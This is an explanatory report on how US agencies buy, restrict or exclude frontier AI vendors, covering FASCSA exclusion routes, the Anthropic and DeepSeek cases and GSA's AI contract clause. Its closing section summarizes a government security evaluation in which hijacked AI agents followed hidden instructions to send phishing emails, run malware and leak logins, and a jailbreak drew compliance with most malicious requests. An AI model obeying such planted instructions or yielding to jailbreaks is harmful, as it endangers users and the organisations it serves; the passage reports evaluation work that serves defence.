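# How governments decide whether to buy from, restrict or exclude frontier AI companies

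## Who decides, and what powers they have

A frontier AI vendor develops the most capable general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Government customers use these models to draft documents, write software, search intelligence reports and plan military operations. Governments also test some models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and occasionally exclude a vendor from their systems as a security risk.

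In the United States, different bodies make these decisions under different laws, and no single office decides for the whole government. One agency can lawfully keep using a model that another has lawfully excluded. Most of these laws are older than the market for frontier models. The main statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), dates from 2018. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, traces it to a 2017 directive in which the Department of Homeland Security barred agencies from using products of the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. The concern then was that a hostile state might tamper with a product. Much of the litigation in 2026 was about whether the older statutes also cover an AI vendor that refuses a customer's contract terms.

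### Five decisions behind the word "ban"

News reports use "ban" for decisions that differ considerably in who makes them and how far they reach. The mildest is declining to buy. An agency can pick another vendor or let a contract run out without finding that the rejected vendor is dangerous. It can also act on security concerns without an exclusion order. In July 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the main buying office of the civilian government, added a notice to its purchasing rules that lets it reject a bidder over supply chain risk, even when the solicitation did not list that risk as a criterion, according to Mondaq's *GSA Introduces New Provision And Clause On Supply Chain Risk Monitoring*. A companion clause lets GSA remove a product from an existing contract, refuse an extension or terminate the contract if the vendor cannot reasonably mitigate a risk.

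Before software runs on a government network, a senior official of the agency signs an authorisation to operate, which accepts the security risk on the agency's behalf. Without it, an agency may have a contract for a model but be unable to use it. A refusal applies only to one installation, so another agency may authorise the same model hosted in a different way.

Exclusion bars a company, or one of its products, from future purchases, whether the company would sell directly or through a contractor. Products the agency already uses stay in place. Taking them out requires a removal order, which is more disruptive because someone has to find and replace every copy, including copies inside other firms' products.

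Procurement law cannot ban private buyers from using a company's products. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign information technology on the American market, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, keeps a "Covered List" of communications equipment and services that it treats as security threats. The government's purchasing decisions can still affect private buyers. Mayer Brown points out that the FCC must list communications equipment based on a "specific determination" by the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), the interagency body that reviews suppliers to the government.

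### The agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices once for many agencies, through standing contracts called the Multiple Award Schedule and, since 2025, through OneGov deals that it makes directly with technology vendors. Agencies can buy products on the schedule but don't have to. Section 1326 of title 41 of the U.S. Code makes each agency head responsible for assessing the supply chain risk of what the agency buys, and lets him or her avoid, mitigate, transfer or accept that risk. Because agency heads may accept a risk, two of them can lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same vendor on the same evidence. When one agency buys through another, the duty to assess risk normally stays with the agency that funds the purchase.

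The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the President's executive office, writes the policy that agencies follow when they buy and use AI. One of its senior officials chairs the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), but OMB does not sign exclusion orders.

The Pentagon has the widest range of powers. It has been called the Department of War since September 2025, though its name in statute is still the Department of Defense. It includes the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines which AI models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability, but this determination does not exclude any company.

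The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. The Secretary of Homeland Security, not CISA, signs exclusion orders for civilian agencies. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the intelligence agencies, signs exclusion orders for those agencies.

The last body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models with their developers' agreement. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It cannot exclude any company, but other bodies may use its test results as evidence. The U.S. Code gives the Commerce Department, "including" NIST, a seat on the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC), alongside OMB, GSA, Homeland Security with CISA, the DNI's office, the Justice Department with the FBI, and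 the Pentagon with the NSA. CAISI's findings can therefore reach the FASC through the Commerce Department, but the exclusion statutes don't require officials to ask for a model test before signing an exclusion decision.

### Three routes to exclusion

The Pentagon's own power comes from section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*. Any agency head, including the Secretary of War, can use section 4713 of title 41, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. Section 1323 of title 41, *Functions and authorities*, sets out the route through the council.

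| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 | FASC recommendation, then orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Nobody has to; the signer consults procurement or other relevant officials | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, jointly | The council |
| Who signs | The Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Navy or the Air Force | The head of the agency | Homeland Security for civilian agencies; Defense for itself and most national security systems; the DNI for intelligence agencies and their most restricted systems |
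| What the law requires someone to find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security by reducing supply chain risk, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same, plus a stated scope: one procurement or a class of them | The council must give its basis and explain why less intrusive measures were not reasonably available |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | None | Yes, with 30 days to reply; an urgent case can postpone it | Yes, with 30 days to reply |
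| What it covers | National security systems, and information technology bought for them | Information technology generally, including cloud services, plus telecoms | The same products, in whichever agencies the order names |
| Can it order removal from systems in use? | Not among the listed actions | Not among the listed actions | Yes |
| Where the supplier can challenge it | Ordinary federal courts, unless the signer has limited disclosure of the reasons | The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), within 60 days | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
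| Expiry | None | December 31, 2033 | December 31, 2033 |

Section 3252 is the quickest of the three to use. A secretary consults, signs a written determination, notifies the congressional committees and can then act. Until December 2024, the secretary first needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The acquisition chief then had to agree to the determination. Congress removed these requirements, along with a limit on how far down the secretary could delegate the power. The notice to Congress must still summarise a risk assessment, but the statute no longer specifies who writes it. Congress made these changes fourteen months before the Pentagon used the power against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

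The secretary may use this power only in a procurement whose specifications, evaluation factors or contract clauses already address supply chain risk. In such a procurement, the secretary may exclude a source that fails a qualification standard or a risk rating, or stop a contractor from subcontracting to it. The power does not cover a contractor's other business. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the Justice Department accepted this limit in the Anthropic litigation, telling the court that Pentagon contractors could keep using Claude commercially and for other agencies' work.

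The secretary can also limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion if he or she finds that disclosing them would do more harm than withholding them. The supplier then cannot challenge the exclusion through a bid protest (a complaint to the Government Accountability Office) or in federal court. A secretary who limits disclosure must also warn other Pentagon components and other federal agencies that face a similar risk, as far as security allows. Section 3252 imposes no such duty when the secretary excludes a supplier openly.

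Under section 4713, the supplier can normally argue its case before the agency decides. The two senior officials must first review any risk assessment that the council's information-sharing agency has made available and conclude that there is a "significant supply chain risk". The agency then tells the supplier that a recommendation exists and gives as much of the reasoning as security and law enforcement interests allow. After the 30 days allowed for a reply, the agency head considers any response, consults the chief information security officer, signs the findings and notifies Congress. The agency head must review each determination every year and may not exclude a supplier solely because it is foreign-owned.

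An agency head who finds an "urgent national security interest" can reverse this sequence by signing the determination first, acting within 60 days, and hearing from the supplier afterwards. The agency head must then complete the skipped steps "as soon as practicable" and notify Congress within seven days of the action. Section 4713 does not define urgency, so the official who invokes it has considerable discretion. Because the section covers the Pentagon, a secretary can use it together with section 3252 against the same supplier. The Secretary of War did this with Anthropic on March 3, 2026, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

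A section 4713 exclusion binds only the agency whose head signed it. The council learns of the exclusion through the agency it has chosen to collect supply chain information. According to Mondaq's *FAR Council Proposes Consolidated Part 40 Framework*, a rule proposed in June 2026 would also require agencies to tell the council whenever they have a reasonable basis to conclude that a source poses a substantial risk. Agencies that learn of another agency's exclusion would still not have to copy it.

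Orders that follow a council recommendation, by contrast, bind the agencies within their scope. The council gathers information, writes a recommendation that identifies the source and the proposed scope, and notifies the supplier. The recommendation then goes to the three signing officials, each of whom decides for a different part of the government. Mayer Brown notes that each can adopt, modify or decline it. One recommendation can therefore lead to three orders, one or none. In 2026 all three officials signed orders against DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of free AI models, but defined the affected products differently, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). If the orders together exclude a product from the whole government, GSA must remove it from its contracts. The officials review their orders at least once a year, and the council's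 procedures must allow for exceptions.

For both FASCSA routes, 41 U.S.C. § 1327 bars bid protests and lets only the D.C. Circuit review an exclusion, subject to further review by the Supreme Court. The judges can strike down an exclusion that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond what the statute allows, insufficiently supported by the record or procedurally defective. They review the record that the official relied on, but only they see the classified parts, so a supplier may have to challenge a decision without seeing the main evidence for it.

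### "An adversary" and "any person"

Each statute defines supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713, whose definition also governs the council, covers acts by "any person", adds "extract data" to the list of acts, and replaces "otherwise subvert" with "otherwise manipulate". It also applies to ordinary information technology and the information on it, not only to national security systems.

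Section 3252 does not define "adversary". The word naturally describes a hostile state or someone working for one, and is a poor fit for a domestic company that the Pentagon had been paying for a year. "Any person" avoids that problem, since a vendor is plainly a person in law. But both lists still include sabotage and malicious insertion. A lawyer can argue that "otherwise manipulate" should be read in light of those terms and so also requires bad intent, or that it stands on its own and does not. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit's judges divided on this question in September 2026, with the majority requiring no malice.

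### A council that issued nothing until 2025

Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) in December 2018, and the council's first public order appeared in September 2025. Late rules explain much of the gap. The Act gave the council one year to write interim procedures, but it did not issue them until September 2020, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). The council completed its final rule in August 2021 (Federal Acquisition Security Council, 2021). No standard clause required contractors to obey an order until December 4, 2023. In early 2024, the law firm Wiley, in *Cyber And Government Procurement*, still described the council as "largely quiet" and reported that it had not recommended any orders.

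So for almost two years the council had its rules and published nothing. The most likely reason is its design. The Act allows the council a programme office but does not require one, calls for only four meetings a year, and sets no deadline for the three signing officials. The *Federal Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2024*, a bill printed in the Congressional Record (2024), would have required a programme office and given the signers 90 days to issue a recommended order or explain in writing why not. It would also have moved the council into the Executive Office of the President under the National Cyber Director and raised the rank of its members. Its sponsor told the House, according to the Record, that the bill gave the council the "teeth and resources" it needed. A House committee approved a successor bill by 40 votes to 1 in February 2026, according to LegiList's *Federal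 Acquisition Security Council Improvement Act of 2026* (2026).

The council was also needed less than its founders may have expected. Separate prohibitions already covered Kaspersky products, ByteDance applications and certain telecoms equipment, and none of them required an interagency recommendation.

### The Acronis order

The DNI signed the first public order, which was against Acronis, a Swiss company that sells backup and cyber security software. The order excluded Acronis and its affiliates from purchases by the intelligence agencies. It also required the removal of Acronis products from those agencies' systems and from systems holding sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly restricted intelligence. The entry on SAM.gov, the government's public register for contractors, lists the order as active from July 11, 2025, but the entry was created on September 15, so about two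 months passed before the public could read it. The entry gives no reasons. Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025) reproduces the text, which refers to the notice Acronis received and to further information on a classified network.

The order formally applied only to the intelligence community, and no equivalent order covered civilian agencies. Three days after it was posted, GSA nonetheless took Acronis off GSA Advantage, the civilian government's main online shop, and announced that it would modify its schedule contracts to remove the products, according to Wiley's *First FASC Order Could Broadly Impact ICT Supply Chains and National Security* (2025). The law requires removal from the schedules only when orders collectively exclude a supplier across the government, which the DNI's single order did not do. But Inside Government Contracts found nothing in the rules that explicitly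 prevents an agency from adopting another official's order.

That order came on July 31, 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security excluded Acronis from civilian agencies' purchases and gave the agencies 180 days to remove its products. This time the public got an explanation. Legal 500's *DHS Extends Acronis Exclusion And Removal To Civilian Agencies* (2026) reports that it was based on backup and security tools having privileged or root access to a customer's systems, the highest level of control over them. Agencies had 60 days from the signing to ask for an exception, but the department published its notice only on October 30, a month after that window had closed.

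An order also creates duties for contractors. A clause of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for government purchasing, requires them to check SAM.gov for new orders at least every three months. If a new order could affect their supply chain, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or a subcontractor have supplied the product to the government or used it on a government contract. A contractor that finds such a case must report it within three business days and follow up within ten more; a newer version of the clause sets 72 hours for the first report. The prohibition applies to new contracts, and to older ones only once the agency has amended them, but the duty to report applies even before the amendment. According to Mayer Brown, the clause does not provide for the cost of replacing the product.

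It is unclear how much this check catches. The rule proposed in June 2026 would define a reasonable inquiry as a review of information the company can already access, with no internal or external audit. That may be enough to find a branded backup program. But a subcontractor's software can use an AI model without the prime contractor having any record of it, and the prime contractor can then honestly report nothing. The check also depends on a public entry that companies can consult, and Steptoe found in October 2026 that the Pentagon had still not posted one for its exclusion of Anthropic. The June proposal would put single-agency exclusions under the same rules, so every company submitting an offer would also be declaring that it complied with them.

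## Buying AI for the whole civilian government: the GSA's deals and contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has a large influence on which AI models civilian agencies can buy easily and on what terms. These are usually the practical questions, because agencies seldom need a formal order to keep a model out.

Before civil servants can use a model, GSA and the vendor first agree a OneGov price, and the vendor or its reseller lists the product on the Multiple Award Schedule. The cloud service that hosts the model also needs a security authorisation under the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which GSA runs. Assessors check safeguards such as access control, encryption and logging against a low, moderate or high baseline, depending on how much harm a breach would do. Agencies can reuse that assessment, but an official at each agency must still sign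 the authorisation to operate. FedRAMP covers the security of the service, not the quality of the model's answers, so a model that invents legal citations can run on a service with the highest authorisation.

GSA also runs USAi, a shared AI platform it opened to agencies in August 2025. Staff can try models from several vendors through one interface, so agencies can compare products before ordering.

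### A dollar or less

The first OneGov deals for AI cost agencies almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI would charge each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, and Anthropic matched the price within a week. Google then offered a year of Gemini for Government for $0.47 per agency, with 20% off the list price of its own cloud services, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*. In September 2025 xAI offered Grok at $0.42 per agency for 18 months, and Microsoft offered its Copilot assistant free for up to a year to agencies that already had its most expensive office licence. GSA also arranged with Meta for agencies to use its Llama models, which anyone could already download for free.

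Most of these offers ran out in the second half of 2026. Google has extended its deal twice, first in September 2026 and then to February 28, 2027. GSA announced a deal with OpenAI in September 2026 and said it was renewing expiring agreements "where appropriate". GSA had removed Anthropic's products earlier that year, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

In a September announcement quoted by FedScoop, GSA put the savings from OneGov at nearly $1.7 billion, including $1.4 billion from AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees. The AI savings come to about $400 an employee. If GSA measured the savings against list prices, the total includes licences that many agencies would never have bought at full price, and the reduction in actual spending is probably much smaller.

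Sterling Thomas, chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, expects the end of the introductory prices to slow federal use of AI over the following eight to ten months. Agencies have relied on trials and discounts, he reasons, according to ExecutiveGov. Many will now pay for each token, a fragment of text a few characters long, that the model processes, so costs will climb quickly once thousands of employees use it. Private companies that had encouraged staff to use AI freely have begun to cap daily use, and Thomas sees the same shift starting in government.

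He suggested open-weight models as a cheaper alternative. Developers publish these models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so an agency can run the models on its own computers. But foreign companies build many of them, which restricts their use in government. At the same event, Justin Herman of Cognition, which sells an AI coding agent, recommended fixed-price contracts tied to results, because contracts that charge by usage tend to increase usage.

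An agency that has trained its staff on one product and built its procedures around it has little bargaining power when the price rises. Excluding that vendor later would also be more disruptive. The purchasing rules are meant to limit this dependence, mainly by requiring that agencies can take their data elsewhere.

### What OMB requires of buyers

Three memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the policy in force when GSA drafted its contract clause in 2026. Two date from April 2025 and replaced a pair from the previous administration. M-25-21 governs how agencies use AI. Before an agency relies on a system for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety, it must test the system, write an impact assessment and arrange human oversight. M-25-22 governs purchases under solicitations issued from October 2025. It requires agencies to settle data ownership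 in the contract, stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, guard against dependence on one vendor and favour American AI.

The third, M-26-04 of December 2025, carries out a July 2025 executive order against what the White House calls "woke AI". It applies two "unbiased AI principles" to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A model must be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and it must be ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts and ask vendors for documents that describe the model, including the vendor's acceptable use policy. So OMB expected vendors to have their own rules on what customers may do.

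OMB's memoranda bind agencies, but vendors take on the duties only when their contracts include them. GSA therefore wrote a standard clause, numbered 552.239-7001, for its own acquisition regulation, the GSAR. GSA produced three versions of the clause between March and September 2026.

### The any-lawful-use term

GSA published the first draft of its contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on March 6, 2026. The draft contained an any-lawful-use term, which would give the government an irrevocable licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It also said the system must not refuse to produce an output because of the contractor's or model developer's discretionary policies. The clause would override any conflicting commercial terms from the vendor.

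A vendor can enforce its usage policy through the customer's contract, filters that screen prompts and answers, and the model's training. The March draft would have overridden the contract terms and, on a natural reading, barred the filters from blocking lawful government requests. But it said that the ban on refusals did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights. A vendor could therefore have breached the contract if a filter blocked a request, but not if the model had been trained to decline the same request. A strict contracting officer might still have disputed that distinction.

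The draft's last paragraph, which drew little notice, let the agency and the contractor revise the licence by agreement when the agency placed an order. The any-lawful-use term was therefore a default, and a vendor with enough bargaining power could have negotiated limits with one agency at a time.

The draft appeared three days after the Secretary of War excluded Anthropic, which had resisted the Pentagon's demand for such a term. GSA had probably written the text before the exclusion rather than in response to it, because the clause's heading is dated February 2026.

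Contractors objected immediately. In *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) counted the licence and the ban on refusals among the most significant practical concerns for contractors that use commercial AI platforms with built-in safety guardrails. For example, a reseller cannot switch off the developer's filters, but the March draft would have made it responsible for them.

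GSA dropped both terms in the second draft, published on June 17. The new licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and only the commercially available features needed to fulfil it. An agency that wanted an unusual use would have to write it into the order, and the vendor could then decline the work. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. But the June draft also removed the freedom to revise terms order by order. Pullin and colleagues read it as requiring the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

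The version that GSA issued on September 28 does not appear to have revived the March terms. Neither Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) nor MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* mentions them, though both describe the new version in detail. The clause still overrides a vendor's commercial agreements wherever the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). For example, a vendor's standard terms cannot restore a right to train on government data. But a vendor's limit on a particular use conflicts with the clause only if another provision requires the vendor to allow that use, and the clause no longer includes the provision that required vendors to allow every lawful use.

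The September text expanded the government's power to stop using a model. The government can now suspend use "at any time", whereas in June GSA had proposed letting it suspend use until the contractor had dealt with performance problems.

### How the other terms changed

| | March draft | June draft | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Schedule contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", with no definition of the phrase | All GSA contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except for incidental use and common products such as word processors | Purchases in which LLM functions are a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it |
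| Permitted government use | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under vendor policy | The purposes and scope of the contract or order | No reported return to the March terms |
| Foreign components | Prohibited | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled LLMs; incidental foreign parts allowed if they create no security or foreign-control risk | The same duty to maximise, with an exception for fully open models in subcontracts |
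| Data rights | Government owns inputs, outputs and custom work; no training on its data | The same, but the contractor keeps its own background data "in its original form" | Contractor also keeps modified background data and general improvements that do not draw on government data |
| Subcontractors | Contractor answers for every company that provides, operates or licenses the AI | Separate duties for four supplier roles | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
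| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, for any confirmed or suspected incident | Within 72 hours, for any incident affecting a company that handles government data | Within 72 hours, for incidents affecting the contracted LLM that may affect government data |

**Foreign components.** The March prohibition covered any AI component that a non-American entity had made, developed or controlled, including, as Pullin and colleagues point out, open-source data and research. Few vendors could have complied, because AI companies build on open-source software to which programmers all over the world contribute. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists the questions GSA put to the public in June, which suggest that it had a narrower danger in mind. GSA asked whether the clause dealt adequately with foreign owners who might covertly change a model, and so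 alter government data or decisions, while the contracting company stayed the same.

The September clause addresses that danger partly by requiring contractors to investigate and report whether anyone has modified the model to meet a foreign government's requests or requirements, according to MeriTalk. A vendor that had adjusted its model to comply with European law would presumably have to report the change.

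In June GSA proposed requiring contractors to pass duties down to the developer of any model they used, even if the developer had only published the model for download. Nvidia objected that such a developer might never receive government data and could not meet the terms, so the rule would shut open models out of government contracts. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reports that Nvidia also submitted a letter that more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Palantir, had signed in defence of open-weight models.

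Nvidia got most of what it wanted. It had argued in its comment that obligations "should follow the data", and under the September clause a subcontractor takes on duties only if it handles government data. GSA also exempted fully open models from the foreign-control terms that contractors must pass down. The exemption covers only models whose developers publish the architecture, code and data as well as the weights, which excludes most well-known open models because they come with weights alone. This exclusion may have little practical effect, because a company that only posts weights online never handles the government's data and so falls outside the subcontracting rule anyway. The main contractor's own duty to maximise American systems still applies.

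**Responsibility for other companies' models.** Palantir, which sells software platforms that run models from several developers, made the most sweeping objection. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, arguing that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does, and that GSA had no independent authority to make a government-wide rule. GSA kept the clause but narrowed the list of subcontractors that a contractor must bind to it. The contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause and must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors, where the June draft asked for due diligence. The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) notes that a contractor can sometimes rely on existing certifications and subcontractors' attestations, which makes vetting easier.

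The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of companies that sell commercial products to the government, had more success. It told GSA that the clause's broad wording would discourage contractors from using AI at all. In September GSA excluded contractors' internal office systems and products in which the LLM is incidental from the clause. The coalition also complained that contractors could not force developers to reveal a model's intermediate steps in as much detail as GSA had proposed. MeriTalk reports that contractors now have to supply a summary of the steps the system records but need not explain the model's internal reasoning.

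The PSC had asked for a phased timetable. GSA gave contractors three weeks between issuing the clause and putting it into effect, but planned to add it to existing schedule contracts later, through a round of contract changes called Refresh 34.

**Data.** GSA kept its main demands throughout. The government owns what it puts into a model and what comes out, and the vendor may not train on either without express permission and must delete the data when the contract ends. In September GSA took metadata and logs out of the definition of outputs, which helps vendors that need such records to run their services. But a sudden rise in logged questions about one country might still show what an agency is investigating, so the clause protects "government usage context". This means information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works or supports an inference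 about its non-public activities. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test at GSA's public listening session in July.

**Incident reports.** The June wording could have required a contractor to report a breach at a supplier that never handled the government's data. The September clause requires reports only of incidents that may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of that data. The contractor can use a report filed under FedRAMP or another federal scheme if it contains substantially the same information and the contractor sends it to the contracting officer at the same time. The contractor must also report any material violation of the contract within 72 hours of when it actually knows of the violation.

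### The "unbiased AI principles" in a contract

The bias terms became stricter before GSA relaxed them. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that the model followed the two principles, and it named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of ideological dogma. In June GSA removed the example, but it also removed the words "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure compliance. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that contractors cannot guarantee a model's neutrality. An LLM's output varies with the wording of a question, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be, so a vendor would have struggled to prove compliance.

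GSA largely accepted this. The September clause calls for "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model so that it prioritizes accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity and acknowledges uncertainty. If the government terminates an order for cause, the clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of taking the system out of service at 25% of the order's value, whereas the March draft set no limit.

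Tillipman responded "Hallelujah", according to *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). She added that GSA was limited in what it could do because the executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles. Contractors must still provide, on request, documents and testing methods related to the principles, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content".

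Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She supports testing for bias but fears that officials could label content ideological and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another civil liberties group, also thought the clause left officials some room to pressure a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts did. An agency that dislikes a model's political slant could suspend the model under this clause without making any finding about national security, and without the notice to Congress that an exclusion under section 4713 requires.

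### A clause ahead of its rule

GSA issued the September text as a class deviation, which authorises its buyers to depart from the published regulation in a whole category of contracts. Jeffrey Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, signed the memo instructing buyers to follow the deviation text instead of the codified regulation (GSA, 2026). Mondaq's headline misleadingly calls the text a "final rule", but GSA has not yet completed formal rulemaking.

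The deviation let contracting officers use the clause at once, and the clause became standard for new solicitations on October 19. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA's June notice in the Federal Register, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), had mentioned a deviation and formal rulemaking as possible next steps.

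ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that, according to the memo, GSA approved the AI section in July, before the public comment period closed on August 3. But the September text reflects points that companies raised in their comments, so GSA must either have approved an earlier wording in July or have kept revising after the approval.

A deviation remains in place until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA has promised another public comment period before it does the latter, but has given no dates. Formal rulemaking would also require GSA to respond on the public record to objections such as Palantir's about GSA's authority. Until then, GSA can change the terms more easily, in either direction. It could restore the any-lawful-use licence with a revised memo, which would give vendors less warning than a proposed rule.

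GSA adopted the clause, which adds purchasing requirements, as part of an overhaul that generally aims to reduce them. According to GSA's project page, agencies must minimise purchasing policies that do not rest on a statute or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement or do not match the model text for the wider federal rules. An executive order supports the bias terms, but the data and reporting terms have to be justified mainly as essential to sound procurement. This lends some support to Palantir's complaint that the clause contradicts the administration's own priorities.

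### Testing what the government buys

The September clause lets the government run automated assessments of a contractor's model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, but does not require it to. In March GSA had specified that it could test the system as government users receive it, at any time and with its own benchmarks. This matters because a deployed product has filters, standing instructions and often a connection to the agency's documents, any of which can make its answers differ from those of the model its developer tested. Contractors must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or reduces truthfulness. This gives agencies some protection against a model getting worse after they approve it.

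Few agencies have the staff to design such tests, and GSA has partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on evaluation. CAISI has experience measuring models, while GSA has the contracts and a platform where agencies already compare products. The partnership could give agencies a way to check vendors' claims independently, but they would still have to choose the right test. A department that wants help with benefit claims, for example, needs to know how often a model overlooks a relevant fact, which a test of hacking skill would not measure.

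## DeepSeek: exclusion through an interagency council

GSA's contract clause sets terms for vendors that agencies want to buy from, but the government used the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC) to keep out DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer founded in 2023. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. By January 27, its app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded in the United States, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Understanding DeepSeek & What It Means for GovCons* (2025). R1 performed about as well as leading American models and reportedly cost about $5.6 million to train.

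People use DeepSeek's models in two ways, which carry different security risks. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's app or API sends every prompt to servers the company runs. But DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so an American firm can download them, run the model on a server in the United States and build it into a product without sending DeepSeek anything.

### Separate blocks from January 2025

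Several federal bodies restricted DeepSeek on their own devices and networks within days of R1's release. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs Pentagon networks, began blocking it on January 28, 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The Navy also barred it, citing security and ethical concerns. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that on January 31 NASA's chief AI officer prohibited staff from using DeepSeek with the agency's data or on its devices and networks. The House of Representatives' chief administrative officer told staff not to install it on official phones and computers because attackers were already exploiting it to spread malicious software. That threat came from third parties and would have been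 a reason for caution with any app that had become popular so fast.

Commerce Department bureaus told their staff in March 2025 that DeepSeek was banned on government devices, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that some states had already restricted it, starting with Texas and followed by New York on February 10 and Virginia on February 11. Virginia's order also covered agencies' contract employees.

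These officials did not need an exclusion order, because an agency can decide what runs on its own machines. They could therefore act quickly, but each block covered only one organisation. A network block also does little to stop a contractor's product from running a downloaded model. In early 2025, members of both houses of Congress proposed bans on all government devices, and the National Security Council began a review. Congress restricted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' systems in December 2025, but civilian agencies still had no common rule.

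### What CAISI measured

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on September 30, 2025. CAISI tested R1, R1-0528 (an update to R1) and V3.1, and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public tests and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

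DeepSeek's models trailed the best American model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more than DeepSeek's best. CAISI also disputed DeepSeek's reputation for being cheap. Across 13 benchmarks, one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The security results matter more for an exclusion decision. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safety training, R1-0528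 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

The jailbreaking figure depends heavily on the technique used, since a developer may have trained its model against one well-known trick and not another. The hijacking result is more useful to a government buyer, because an agency that connects a model to its email exposes the model to text from strangers. The weakness comes from how DeepSeek trained the model, so it remains when an American company hosts the weights. Filters and limited permissions can reduce the danger but don't remove the weakness.

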